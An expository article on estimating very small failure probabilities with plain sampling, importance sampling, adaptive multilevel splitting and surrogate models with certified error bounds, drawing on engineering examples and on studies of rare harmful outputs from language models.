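# Estimating rare failure probabilities of learned systems with multilevel splitting and certified surrogate models

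## What it takes to estimate a very small failure probability

Rare-event estimation is the part of computational statistics that deals with probabilities too small to estimate by running a system many times and counting. Much of it comes from engineering. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) gives the examples of a bridge under future earthquakes and an aircraft in turbulence. Engineers want the probability that some response of the structure exceeds a safe limit, and each trial requires heavy computation. People who build learned systems, such as neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data, now have the same problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, a failure that occurs in one message in a million would happen about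 2,500 times a day.

One way to reduce the computation is to do most of the sampling on a faster approximation of the system. *Adaptive Reduced Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou, Héas and Rousset, 2023) develops this approach for physical simulations in which the approximation's error has a proven bound at every input. The method fixes a weakness of importance sampling, the standard remedy when plain counting fails.

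### The reference distribution, the score and the level

The problem has three ingredients. The reference distribution π describes how inputs x arise. The true score S* is a number that one gets by running the real, expensive system on x. The final level L is a threshold, and the system fails on x when S*(x) > L. The quantity wanted is

p* = π({x : S*(x) > L}),

the probability that an input drawn from π makes the score exceed the final level.

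In one test problem of Cérou and colleagues, x is a list of 25 random numbers that set how well each patch of a square plate conducts heat. The score is the plate's average temperature, and failure means the plate gets too hot. Computing the score requires solving a large system of equations. Failure happens only when about 11 of the 25 numbers are extreme at once, and p* is near 10⁻¹⁴.

Some failures have no natural score. For example, an agent's tool calls either deleted important data or did not. We can still set S* to 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, and p* is still well defined. Plain sampling and importance sampling require only this binary score, but other methods require more.

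The failure probability depends on the input distribution π as well as on the system. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that very rare inputs can become much more likely when the distribution shifts, especially when an adversary chooses the shift, as with "jailbreak" prompts that bypass a model's safety training. A p* of 10⁻⁶ under ordinary traffic therefore doesn't imply that failures will be rare under adversarial traffic.

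### Random inputs or random outputs

A language model's output can vary because the prompt is random or because the model samples its tokens at random, and the two define different probabilities. Wu and Hilton study random prompts, drawn from one of eight specified distributions. Their models always emit the token (word or word fragment) with the highest score, and they estimate how often that is one particular token. Their target tokens have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. To get accurate reference values, they had to run 2³² random prompts, about 4.3 billion, for each model and distribution, which was feasible because the largest model had four layers.

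In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed and let the answer vary, since deployed models usually pick each token partly at random. They put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B, answering deterministically, gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply. The difference shows how much a test with one answer per prompt can overlook, although the 74.0% is not a failure rate, because a single harmful reply in 10,000 is enough to count a request.

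The same formula covers both cases if x stands for whatever is random: the prompt for Wu and Hilton, the chain of random token choices for Angell and colleagues. The two probabilities can still differ greatly. One model might always fail on one prompt in a million and never on any other, while a second fails on every prompt in one answer out of a million. Averaged over prompts and answers, both fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶. Yet a user who keeps asking the same question will eventually make the second model fail, whatever the question, and will almost never make the first one fail. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewordings of a request can change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the failure rate in deployment.

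### Plain sampling and the clean record

Plain Monte Carlo sampling draws n independent inputs from π, runs the true system on each, and takes the fraction that fail as the estimate. A single run contributes 1 with probability p* and 0 otherwise, so its mean is p* and its variance is p*(1 − p*). Averaging n runs keeps the mean and divides the variance by n. For a tiny probability the error matters only in proportion to p* itself, so one divides the standard deviation by the mean:

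relative error = √((1 − p*) / (n p*)) ≈ 1/√(n p*).

The expected number of failures in the sample is n p*, so precision depends on how many failures occur. A relative error of δ requires about 1/(p* δ²) runs. For p* = 10⁻⁶ and a relative error of 10%, that means 100 million runs, of which about 100 fail. At one second per run, they would take a little over three years. Liu and colleagues suggest on the order of 10⁶ samples for an event of probability 10⁻⁵, which gives ten expected failures and a relative error of about 32%.

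Beck and Zuev point out that the formula doesn't depend on the number of input dimensions or the shape of the failure region, so plain sampling works as well on an irregular, fragmented region as on a simple one. Researchers therefore still use plain sampling to check more sophisticated methods where that is feasible.

With fewer than 1/p* runs, the most likely result is no failures. The probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p*)ⁿ, or about e^(−n p*). For p* = 10⁻⁶, this is 90% after 100,000 runs and 37% after a million. If no run fails, the estimate is zero, the most extreme underestimate possible. Wu and Hilton remark that an estimate of zero cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, add that an overestimate wastes auditing effort on false alarms, while an underestimate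 can hide a real failure mode.

A clean record still supports an upper limit on p*. The 95% limit is the largest p* for which n clean runs have at least a 5% chance of happening. Setting e^(−n p*) = 0.05 gives n p* = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/n. Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it, for n above 30, to surgeons who report operations without complications, and credits the formula to Hanley. A Bayesian analysis that starts with all values of p* equally plausible gives nearly the same limit, 3/(n + 1).

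To support the claim that p* is at most 10⁻⁶, a tester needs three million runs without a failure. A system whose true rate is exactly 10⁻⁶ will complete that many without failing only about 5% of the time, and a system ten times safer will do so about 74% of the time. The rule can therefore usually certify a limit only when the system's true failure rate is well below it. The limit is also loose at realistic numbers of runs. Wu and Hilton allowed each of their methods 65,536 model calls, and that many runs without a failure would give a limit of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, which is higher than every probability in their test.

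### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from another distribution, the proposal q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the switch with weights. For a language model, q might be a copy of the model that researchers have steered towards harmful answers. Let A be the failure set, and let 1_A(x) equal 1 when x lies in A and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing by q gives

p* = ∫ 1_A(x) π(x) dx = ∫ 1_A(x) [π(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

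The last expression is an average under q, so we can estimate p* by drawing inputs from q, running the true system on them, and averaging the weight π(x)/q(x) over all draws, counting zero for those that do not fail. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is p*. The best proposal is π conditioned on A. Every draw from it fails and has weight p*, so a single draw would give the exact answer. We can't use it directly because its density depends on the unknown p*.

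The identity requires only that q give positive probability to every part of the failure set that has positive probability under π, a condition called domination. If q misses a part, the estimate still scatters less as draws are added, but it converges to the probability of the rest. It is then too low by the missed part's probability under π, and more draws from q can't reveal the error.

Domination in this bare sense is a weak guarantee. Suppose a system's failures are timeouts and wrong answers, each with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose q produces a timeout in half of its draws and a wrong answer in one draw out of 100 million, keeping the proportions within each kind as they are under π. Domination holds, but 10,000 draws will contain about 5,000 timeouts and almost certainly no wrong answer. The estimate will then be about 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value, with an apparent relative error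 of 1%. If a wrong answer did turn up, its weight of 50 would raise the estimate to about 0.005, which is 5,000 times the true value. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage and warn that observed weights cannot certify that the proposal covers unobserved failure paths.

### What a proposal costs

The proposals relevant to the method of Cérou and colleagues are simpler. Each is π restricted to a set B that contains the failure set A. Every draw then has the same weight, π(B), and the estimate is π(B) times the fraction of draws that fail. A draw lands in A with probability π(A)/π(B), so it takes π(B)/π(A) draws on average to get one failure. If π(B) is 10⁻⁴ and π(A) is 10⁻⁶, that is 100 draws per failure. A relative error of 10% then takes about 9,900 runs of the true system, compared with 100 million for plain sampling.

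That count excludes the work of finding π(B) and drawing inputs from B. Any relative error in the value used for π(B) produces an equal relative error in the estimate. Sampling from π and discarding everything outside B takes 10,000 tries per draw, or about 100 million tries in all, so it saves time only if testing whether x lies in B is far faster than running the true system. Adaptive multilevel splitting obtains draws from B with many fewer tries by moving a population of inputs through rising thresholds.

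The ratio π(B)/π(A) is a special case of a general measure of how many draws are needed. The relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, of a target distribution η with respect to a proposal μ is the average of ln(η(x)/μ(x)) over inputs x drawn from η. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and infinite when μ assigns zero probability to a set that has positive probability under η. Here η and μ are π conditioned on A and on B, respectively. The ratio η/μ equals π(B)/π(A) everywhere on A, so the relative entropy is ln(π(B)/π(A)). In the example it is ln 100, about 4.6, and its exponential is the number of draws, 100.

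Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that a sample size of roughly the exponential of the relative entropy is, in general, both necessary and sufficient for importance sampling. The result assumes that the logarithm of the ratio η/μ stays close to its average, which is not true of the timeouts and wrong answers. The logarithm is 0 for timeouts and about 17.7 for wrong answers. Its average, 8.9, suggests some 7,000 draws, although a wrong answer appears only once in 100 million. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, give the exact condition: the number of draws has to be large compared with η/μ at nearly all inputs that η produces. For wrong answers, that ratio is 50 million.

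Restricting π to a set B avoids the problem, because the ratio is then constant on A and the rule holds without the proviso. The only remaining risk is that part of A lies outside B.

### A cheap approximation with a proven error

Cérou and colleagues answer that question with two functions, a surrogate S that approximates the true score S* with far less computation, and an error bound E that can be computed for each input and satisfies |S(x) − S*(x)| ≤ E(x). They assume that the bound is certified, meaning proved to hold at every input and not only on average or with high probability. B is the set of inputs whose surrogate score exceeds some level. Every true failure must satisfy S(x) + E(x) > L, so if B contains all inputs that satisfy this inequality, it contains all of A. Checking this requires only S and E, which take little computation. On their test problems, the method took about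 a tenth as much computation as splitting on the true score. On a toy problem, using the surrogate alone gave a probability well below the true one. Their bounds are derived from the mathematics of particular physical equations, and neural networks don't come with such bounds. It remains to find out how much a certified bound helps where one exists, and how useful an estimate is without one.

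## How adaptive multilevel splitting works

Multilevel splitting reaches the failure region in stages. It uses intermediate levels L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₖ below the final level L. An input can exceed a high level only if it also exceeds every lower one, so the failure probability is a product of conditional probabilities:

p* = π(S* > L₁) × π(S* > L₂ | S* > L₁) × … × π(S* > L | S* > Lₖ).

A probability of 10⁻⁶ is the product of six factors of 0.1, or of about 131 factors of 0.9. Factors of that size are easy to estimate by counting if one can sample inputs from π restricted to the region above the previous level.

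Cérou and Guyader (2007), in *Adaptive Particle Techniques and Rare Event Estimation*, trace multilevel splitting to a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris on the transmission of physical particles. Older versions required the user to know the system well enough to choose the levels beforehand. Their adaptive version finds the levels during the run. They tested it on a random process in which the rare event had a known probability of 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰, and with 20,000 particles their estimate was within about 5% of that value.

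### The algorithm

The algorithm works on a population of N inputs, the particles, and discards M of them in each round.

1. Draw N particles independently from π and compute the score of each. Set the running estimate to 1.
2. Sort the particles by score. The M-th lowest score becomes the next level. If it is already above L, go to step 6.
3. Discard the M particles at or below the level, and replace each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor.
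4. Move each copy with a Markov chain that keeps the distribution π restricted to inputs above the level.
5. Multiply the running estimate by 1 − M/N and return to step 2.
6. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of particles that fail. The result is the estimate of p*.

Here the surviving fraction is the same in every round and the levels vary from run to run, whereas in fixed-level splitting the user sets the levels and the surviving fractions vary. Bréhier (2015), in *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm*, points out that fixed-level splitting can perform very poorly if the levels are badly placed. Engineers call the adaptive algorithm with Markov chain moves subset simulation, and it usually discards far more particles per round. The tutorial code by Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, draws 3,000 samples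 per level, keeps the best 300, and grows a chain of nine new states from each.

### Moving the copies

After step 3, the population contains duplicates, which add no information about the region above the level. Step 4 turns them into new inputs using a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state (here, an input) depends only on the one before it.

Suppose an input is a list of 25 independent random numbers. In each chain step, the algorithm picks one of the 25 at random, redraws it from its own distribution, and runs the system on the new list. The copy moves to the new list if the score is still above the current level, and otherwise stays where it was. Each step requires one evaluation of the score, whether or not the copy moves.

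To see why the rule keeps the right distribution, imagine a huge population distributed according to π. Redrawing one number moves as many members from list a to list b as from b to a, so the population as a whole doesn't change. The acceptance rule cancels all moves to lists below the level, but moves between any two lists above it stay balanced. A population that follows π restricted to the region above the level therefore still follows it after the step. In *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, Cérou and Guyader (2014) state the rule for any proposal with this two-way balance under π.

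A chain mixes well when its state soon becomes nearly independent of where it started. Keeping the distribution doesn't guarantee this, since a chain that rejects every move keeps the distribution but produces only duplicates. Even a chain that accepts every redraw leaves about seven of the 25 numbers untouched after 30 steps, because it chooses numbers at random and picks some more than once. Larger moves are more likely to land below the level and be rejected, while smaller moves are accepted more often but leave the copy close to its parent.

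The difficulty grows with the number of dimensions. According to *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011), the original Metropolis algorithm produces chains whose states are very highly correlated in high-dimensional problems, so subset simulation uses a modified version. Parulekar and Liu, who apply adaptive splitting to language models, use local gradient information to propose better moves.

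### A worked example

A run with p* = 10⁻⁶, N = 1,000, M = 100 and 30 chain steps per copy takes about 131 rounds, because each round multiplies the estimate by 0.9 and ln(10⁻⁶)/ln(0.9) is 131.1. The chains need 131 × 100 × 30 = 393,000 score evaluations, and the initial draw needs another 1,000. At one second per evaluation, the run takes about four and a half days.

We can calculate the error by treating the rounds as independent. Estimating a probability of 0.9 from 1,000 independent draws has a relative variance of 0.1/(0.9 × 1,000), or 0.00011. When independent estimates are multiplied, their relative variances roughly add if they are small, so 131 rounds give a relative variance of 0.0146. The relative error is the square root of that, 12.1%. Plain sampling needs 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.0146), or nearly 70 million runs, for the same error, which would take more than two years at one second per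 run.

Splitting's advantage over plain sampling grows quickly as p* falls. For a given relative error, the number of runs is roughly proportional to 1/p* in plain sampling and to the square of ln(1/p*) in splitting. Going from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ therefore multiplies the number of runs by a thousand for plain sampling and by a little more than two for splitting. With 30 chain steps per copy, splitting needs fewer runs than plain sampling only when p* is below about 6 × 10⁻⁴. Even 394,000 runs are too many for a very computationally demanding system, so Cérou, Héas and Rousset do most of the splitting on a surrogate score.

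The error is not very sensitive to M. With M = 1 it is 11.8%, hardly better, and the total number of copies is about the same. But a run then takes about 13,800 rounds, which must happen one after another, whereas the copies within a round can move in parallel. Discarding 900 of the 1,000 particles each time takes only five or six rounds but raises the error to about 23%.

### The idealised theorems

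The exact results about the algorithm assume that the score has a continuous distribution, so independent draws never tie, and that every replacement particle is an independent draw from π restricted to scores above the current level. A chain of finite length can only approximate such a draw.

Under these premises, the case M = 1 can be worked out by hand. Replacing each score by −ln of the probability that a random input exceeds it preserves the order of the particles, so the algorithm makes the same choices, and the final level becomes ln(1/p*). The new scores follow the exponential distribution with mean 1. This distribution is memoryless, so the amounts by which the particles exceed the current level follow the same distribution, whatever that level is. The smallest of N such amounts is 1/N on average, so the level rises in independent random steps of average size 1/N, and the number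 of rounds J follows a Poisson distribution with mean N ln(1/p*).

In the example, the number of rounds has a mean of 13,816 and a standard deviation of about 118. Each round multiplies the estimate by 0.999, so a deviation of 118 rounds changes the estimate by about 12%. This variation causes the relative error. The mean of (1 − 1/N)ᴶ over the Poisson distribution of J is exactly p*, so the estimate is unbiased. Its relative variance is exactly (1/p*)^(1/N) − 1.

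Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, prove that the estimate is unbiased for every N and every M below N. They also expand the variance for large N. The formula printed in their paper contradicts their own exact result for M = 1, but their theorem on computing cost implies the correct one. Writing ℓ for ln(1/p*), it is

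relative variance ≈ (1/N) × [ℓ + (ℓ² + (M − 1)ℓ)/(2N)],

which gives 12.1% in the example. The central limit theorem that Cérou and Guyader announced in 2007 covers the case in which N and M grow in proportion. It says that the estimates then scatter around p* in a bell curve, and its variance formula also gives 12.1%. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015), in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting*, hold M constant while N grows. Their limiting relative variance is ℓ/N, or 11.8% as a relative error, slightly low because M = 100 is not negligible next to N = 1,000.

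Less is known when chains replace the independent draws. Cérou and Guyader proved in 2014 that the estimate still converges to p* and satisfies a central limit theorem as N grows, and that choosing the levels adaptively loses no precision compared with the best fixed levels. Their version moves every particle in each round, not only the copies, which would take ten times as many evaluations in the example. For a finite population, chains introduce some bias and make the particles depend on one another. Both effects vanish only as the number of chain steps goes to infinity, so the 12% in the example is a best case.

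Random processes that unfold in time are an important exception, because the algorithm doesn't need the kind of Markov chain described above. It can copy a surviving path up to the moment it first passes the level and continue it with new random numbers. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) proved in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* that the estimate is then unbiased for any score, N and M. This applies to a language model that samples its answer token by token, if unfinished answers can be scored.

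### Ties

Scores tie when they take only certain values, or when a copy has not moved away from its parent. Suppose five particles share the lowest score and M is 1. If the algorithm discards only one of them and multiplies by 1 − 1/N, the next level will be the same as the last. Repeating this step lowers the estimate without raising the level, so the final estimate is too low. In a test by Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, this mistake gave an estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻¹². The remedy is to discard every particle at or below the level and multiply by one minus the fraction discarded.

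If all N particles tie below the final level, no survivor is left to copy and the run returns zero. With a binary score, either all the initial particles score 0 and the run ends, or the algorithm discards the zeros and its estimate is the fraction of particles that failed, as in plain sampling. Splitting therefore needs a score with intermediate values, and whether a neural network provides one is a separate problem. Ties at or above the final level do no harm, and neither do occasional ties between a copy and its parent. Cérou and Guyader break the latter at random and show that they don't affect the central limit theorem.

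### Chains that don't mix and regions that get lost

If the copies barely move, the population can't rise much above the best of the initial draws. In the example, the best of 1,000 draws typically lies near the level that one input in 1,000 exceeds, and p* is a thousand times smaller than that probability. A run that stalls there is easy to recognise. Chains that move freely within one part of the input space but can't cross to another are more dangerous, because the levels keep rising and the run looks normal.

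This happens when failures lie in several separate regions. At low levels the regions are connected, and the particles spread over all of them. As the level rises, the points connecting the regions fall below it. After that, a region can gain particles only by copying those it already has, so an empty region stays empty. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, describe chains that become trapped in one part of the input space in this way and give inaccurate estimates. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) explains that early levels have so much influence because the method starts from a much larger failure domain and shrinks it step by step towards the real one. A region that looks unimportant at early levels may contain most of the actual failures.

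Random copying leaves the population descended from fewer and fewer of the initial particles, even when the chains work well. In the example, only about 70 of the 1,000 initial particles have descendants in the final population. In one run with 20 paths, Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues found that all the final paths descended from two ancestors.

Several methods are designed to keep particles in more regions. Kanjilal and Bect choose the intermediate regions so that particles survive in several directions. Kinnear and DiazDelaO's *Branching Subset Simulation* (2022) divides the input space into parts during the run and restarts the algorithm in each part. Their method is less likely to get stuck, but neither approach can recover a region that no particle has entered.

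### Apparent bias

Losing a region can also make the results of repeated runs misleading. Suppose a system times out with probability 10⁻⁷ and gives a wrong answer with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷, so that p* is 10⁻⁶. Suppose also that above a certain level, which one input in 100 exceeds, the chains can't cross between the two kinds of input, and that every input on the wrong-answer side already fails. Wrong answers then make up 9 in 100,000 of the probability above that level. A population of 1,000 at that level contains 0.09 of them on average, and about 91% of runs contain none.

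Those runs all return about 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the true value, with a scatter of only about 13%. The other 9% return about 10⁻⁵ on average, ten times the true value. The mean over all runs is still 10⁻⁶, but hardly any run comes near it. Someone who makes ten runs has a 41% chance of getting ten estimates that are close to one another but all too low by a factor of ten. This is known in the splitting literature as apparent bias. The estimator is unbiased, but it looks biased in any sample too small to include the rare runs that raise the average to the true value.

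Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues measured the effect on a particle that diffuses from one valley to another through either an upper or a lower channel. They made six million runs with 100 paths each and used the horizontal position as the score. In 99% of the runs with a non-zero estimate, all successful paths took the lower channel, and the average estimate was 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹. In about one in 2,700 of them, all successful paths took the upper channel, and the average was 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The overall mean was 6.8 × 10⁻¹¹, so a typical run's estimate was too low by a factor of almost four. The upper-channel runs contributed three quarters of the total, but a series of 100 runs would have had a 96% chance of including none of them.

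The upper channel was in fact the more likely route. With the distance from the starting point as the score instead, about half of the successful runs went through each channel, and the confidence interval for the upper channel's contribution became about 40 times narrower. In a second landscape, all four scores tested did about equally well when there was only one route. With two routes, one of the scores gave much larger fluctuations, so the problem came from the competing routes and not from the small probability.

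A small population can cause a milder form of the problem even under ideal conditions. With N = 10, M = 1 and p* = 10⁻⁶, the median estimate is about half of p*, and occasional large estimates bring the mean up to p*. With N = 1,000, the median is less than 1% below p*.

Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues advise repeating the estimate with different scores and population sizes, and adding runs until the confidence intervals overlap. Unbiased estimates of the same probability must agree in the long run, so a lasting disagreement means that some of the intervals are too narrow. In the two-channel problem at a lower temperature, the intervals still did not overlap after six million runs. Agreement is weaker evidence, since two scores may both lead away from the same region. When the copies move by Markov chains, the estimates are only approximately unbiased, and a disagreement may also mean that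 the chains are too short, so it is worth repeating the run with longer chains too.

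## Why an accurate surrogate can still give the wrong probability

The simplest way to avoid running a slow system hundreds of thousands of times is to build a surrogate and use only the surrogate from then on. The estimate of p* is then π(S > L), the probability that the surrogate score exceeds the final level. Engineers call this the response surface method. How far we can trust the estimate depends on what we know about the surrogate's error.

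### Three kinds of error statement

An average-error bound limits the typical gap between the surrogate and the true score, most commonly measured by the root-mean-square error, √(∫ (S − S*)² dπ). A high-probability bound limits how often the gap exceeds a tolerance γ, so that π(|S − S*| > γ) ≤ ε for some small ε. A certified bound limits the gap to E(x) at every input x.

Only the certified bound limits the surrogate's error in the tail. Suppose that the failure probability p* is 10⁻⁶, and that a surrogate is exact on the 99.9999% of inputs that are not failures but scores every failure too low by 5, which puts it below the final level. The surrogate's estimate of p* is then zero, even though its mean absolute error is only 5 × 10⁻⁶ and its root-mean-square error is only 0.005.

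Testing the surrogate on random inputs is unlikely to expose this. A test set of 100,000 inputs will most likely contain no failures, so the surrogate passes without a single error. By the rule of three, with 95% confidence, the surrogate's error exceeds the largest error found in n tests on at most about 3/n of all inputs. For 100,000 tests, that is 3 × 10⁻⁵, or thirty times p*.

*Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) reviews attempts to turn such tests into a guarantee. One method shifts the surrogate towards failure until it is not too optimistic at any of the n test inputs. With a chosen confidence, the shifted surrogate is then too optimistic on at most a fraction of inputs of order log(n)/n. Any upper limit on p* has to include that fraction, so n must be many times 1/p* for the limit to be close to p*. The test set alone then needs as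 many runs of the true system as plain sampling. Bousquet concludes that most surrogate methods still lack the guarantees needed to certify a critical system.

### Wrong at every accuracy

Li and Xiu (2010), in *Evaluation of failure probability via surrogate models*, constructed cases in which improving the surrogate never corrects the estimate. In one, the true score equals the final level at every input, so nothing exceeds it and p* is zero. The surrogate is too high by 1/N everywhere, so it converges to the true score as N grows, but the estimated failure probability is 1 for every N. In another, half of the inputs fail and the other half score exactly at the final level. A polynomial fitted to this step oscillates around the level in the safe half and exceeds it on about half of the inputs there. The estimate is therefore about 3/4 instead of 1/2, however high the polynomial's degree.

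Li and Stinis (2015), in *Efficient failure probability calculation through mesh refinement*, cite this result as showing that plain surrogate sampling is "fundamentally flawed". That is a little strong, because in both cases at least half of all inputs lie exactly on the threshold. If the score has a continuous distribution, π(S > L) converges to p* as the average error goes to zero. In practice, however, the remaining error has to be small compared with p*, and for a surrogate fitted to ordinary inputs, the error grows relative to p* as failures become rarer.

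In *Integration of Local and Global Surrogates for Failure Probability Estimation*, Gaymann, Cardenas and colleagues (2026) simulated the chemistry behind the shock wave of a spacecraft entering Titan's atmosphere, with four uncertain inputs, and fitted a polynomial to 70 runs. The polynomial overestimated the failure probability by 3% when they set the threshold so that 1% of inputs fail, and by 49.5% when they set it so that 0.1% fail. None of the 70 runs had landed in the smaller failure region.

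### Re-running the true system near the boundary

Li and Xiu address this by using the surrogate only where its score is clearly above or below the failure threshold L. They draw a large number of inputs from π and compute the surrogate score of each. Inputs that score above L + γ count as failures, and inputs that score below L − γ count as safe. For inputs in between, a range later authors call the buffer zone, they run the true system and use its result.

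The half-width γ depends on the surrogate's error and on the accuracy wanted. An input outside the zone gets the wrong verdict only if the surrogate's error there exceeds γ. If the root-mean-square error is δ, Chebyshev's inequality says that this happens with probability at most (δ/γ)². To keep the error in the probability below ε, it is therefore enough to choose

γ > δ/√ε.

This condition is demanding when the probability is small. If p* is near 10⁻⁶ and the allowed error ε is a tenth of that, or 10⁻⁷, the zone's half-width must be about 3,200 times δ. If the surrogate score follows a standard normal distribution under π, about one input in a million exceeds L = 4.75. With δ = 0.001, the zone then reaches down to a score of 1.59 and contains 5.6% of all inputs. With δ = 0.0015, it contains half of them. If 0.001 were instead a bound on the error at every input, a half-width of 0.001 would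 be enough, and the zone would contain about one input in 100 million.

The true root-mean-square error is seldom available, so Li and Xiu give an iterative version with no preset width. It runs the true system on the inputs in batches, starting with those whose surrogate scores are closest to L, and stops when a batch no longer changes the estimate. They tested it on a quantity that decays at a random rate, with a failure probability of 0.0035 and a million sampled inputs. With polynomials of degree 11 or more, 200 to 300 true runs gave the same result as running the true system on all million inputs. With degree 5, the procedure stopped after 1,000 true runs with an error of 0.0025, about 70% of the failure probability, so an unchanged estimate is weak evidence that the zone is wide enough.

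Later users have adjusted the stopping rule without removing this weakness. In *Estimating Failure Probability with Neural Operator Hybrid Approach*, Li, Feng and Wang (2023) use neural networks as surrogates and stop only after several batches have barely changed the estimate. In *Determination of Bond Wire Failure Probabilities in Microelectronic Packages*, Casper, Römer and Schöps (2016) apply the method to overheating wires in chips and warn that the result may depend on the batch size, which the user has to find by trial and error.

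Gaymann and colleagues further reduce the number of true runs by fitting a second, local surrogate inside the zone. In the Titan problem, 56 more runs reduced the error at the 0.1% threshold from 49.5% to 0.2%. The width of the zone is again the weak point, because they set it from the largest error at training inputs fairly close to the boundary, and a surrogate's errors at the inputs it was fitted to tend to understate its errors elsewhere. In a one-dimensional test, the first zone didn't fully enclose the boundary, and an error of 1.6% remained until they doubled the width. Their method also assumes that there is only one such boundary region.

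### Missed mass

Importance sampling with a surrogate goes further than the buffer zone, because it runs the true system on every input that it counts as a failure. False alarms from the surrogate then waste runs but don't bias the estimate. Failures to which the surrogate gives low scores are a different matter. If B is the region from which the surrogate leads the sampler to draw, then

p* = π(S* > L and x in B) + π(S* > L and x outside B).

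Draws from B can estimate only the part of the failure probability that lies inside B. The part outside is the missed mass, which must be zero for domination to hold. Cérou and colleagues point out that one can't check this systematically, because the true score is available only at the few inputs the system has been run on.

The system in the earlier example times out with probability 10⁻⁷ and gives a wrong answer with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷. Suppose the surrogate predicts running times well but gives wrong answers the same scores as harmless inputs. Let B have probability 10⁻⁵ and contain all the timeouts and none of the wrong answers. Of 10,000 draws from B, about 100 fail, so the estimate is 10⁻⁷ with an apparent relative error of 10%. Repeated runs give similar estimates, and a million draws reduce the apparent error to 1%, but the true failure probability is 10⁻⁶, ten times the estimate,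 because the estimate omits the wrong answers.

The samples do not reveal this error. All draws have the same weight, failures are plentiful, and the surrogate agrees with the true score wherever anyone compares them. A system whose only failures were the timeouts, with a true failure probability of 10⁻⁷, would produce the same data. This error is worse than the apparent bias of splitting on the true score, because no run can find the wrong answers, so even the average over many runs is wrong.

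Retraining the surrogate on the new runs doesn't help, because they all come from B. A buffer zone helps only if the wrong answers have surrogate scores close to L. One could sample outside B, but it would take 300 million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the missed probability is below 10⁻⁸, a tenth of the estimate.

Lowering the surrogate threshold makes B larger, so fewer failures can fall outside it, but it also requires more true runs per failure. Cérou and colleagues warn against a high threshold because the region the surrogate then selects is very small and usually too far from the true failure region. Without a limit on the surrogate's error, the missed mass is guaranteed to be zero only if B is the whole input space.

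### What a certified bound adds

A certified bound supplies that limit, because it keeps the true score between S − E and S + E. Every failure has S + E > L, and every input with S − E > L is certain to fail, so

π(S − E > L) ≤ p* ≤ π(S + E > L).

Both ends of the interval depend only on the surrogate and its error bound E, so computing them requires no further runs of the true system. If the surrogate gave low scores to the wrong answers in the example, a valid E would have to be large for those answers, so they would still count towards the upper end.

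In the normal example, with L = 4.75 and the same E at every input, the interval comes straight from the normal distribution:

| Error bound E | Lower end | Upper end | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.8 × 10⁻⁵ | about 20,000 |

The surrogate alone is enough to determine the order of magnitude of the failure probability when E = 0.1, but when E = 1 the interval runs from one failure in 220 million inputs to one in 11,000.

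Even the looser bound can still guide sampling. Drawing inputs only from the region where S + E > L misses no failures, and with E = 1 that region has probability 8.8 × 10⁻⁵. If p* is 10⁻⁶, about one draw in 88 fails, so about 8,700 runs of the true system give a relative error of 10%.

The bound accounts for the surrogate's error but not for sampling error. In realistic problems, the two ends of the probability interval have no formula, so one has to estimate them by splitting on S − E and S + E. These runs have the same statistical error as any other splitting run and can also lose a failure region. Larger populations and longer chains are practical here because each step evaluates only the surrogate and its bound.

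### How small the bound has to be

Whether a given E is small depends on how fast the tail falls near L. Let h be the density of the surrogate score at L divided by the probability of exceeding L. Raising the level by a small amount t multiplies the tail probability by about e^(−ht), so the upper end of the interval is about e^(2hE) times the lower end. For the standard normal distribution at 4.75, h is 4.95, so the tail probability falls by a factor of e for every 0.2 that the level rises. The upper end is then about 2.7 times the lower end when E = 0.1, and E must be below 0.07 to keep this ratio below 2.

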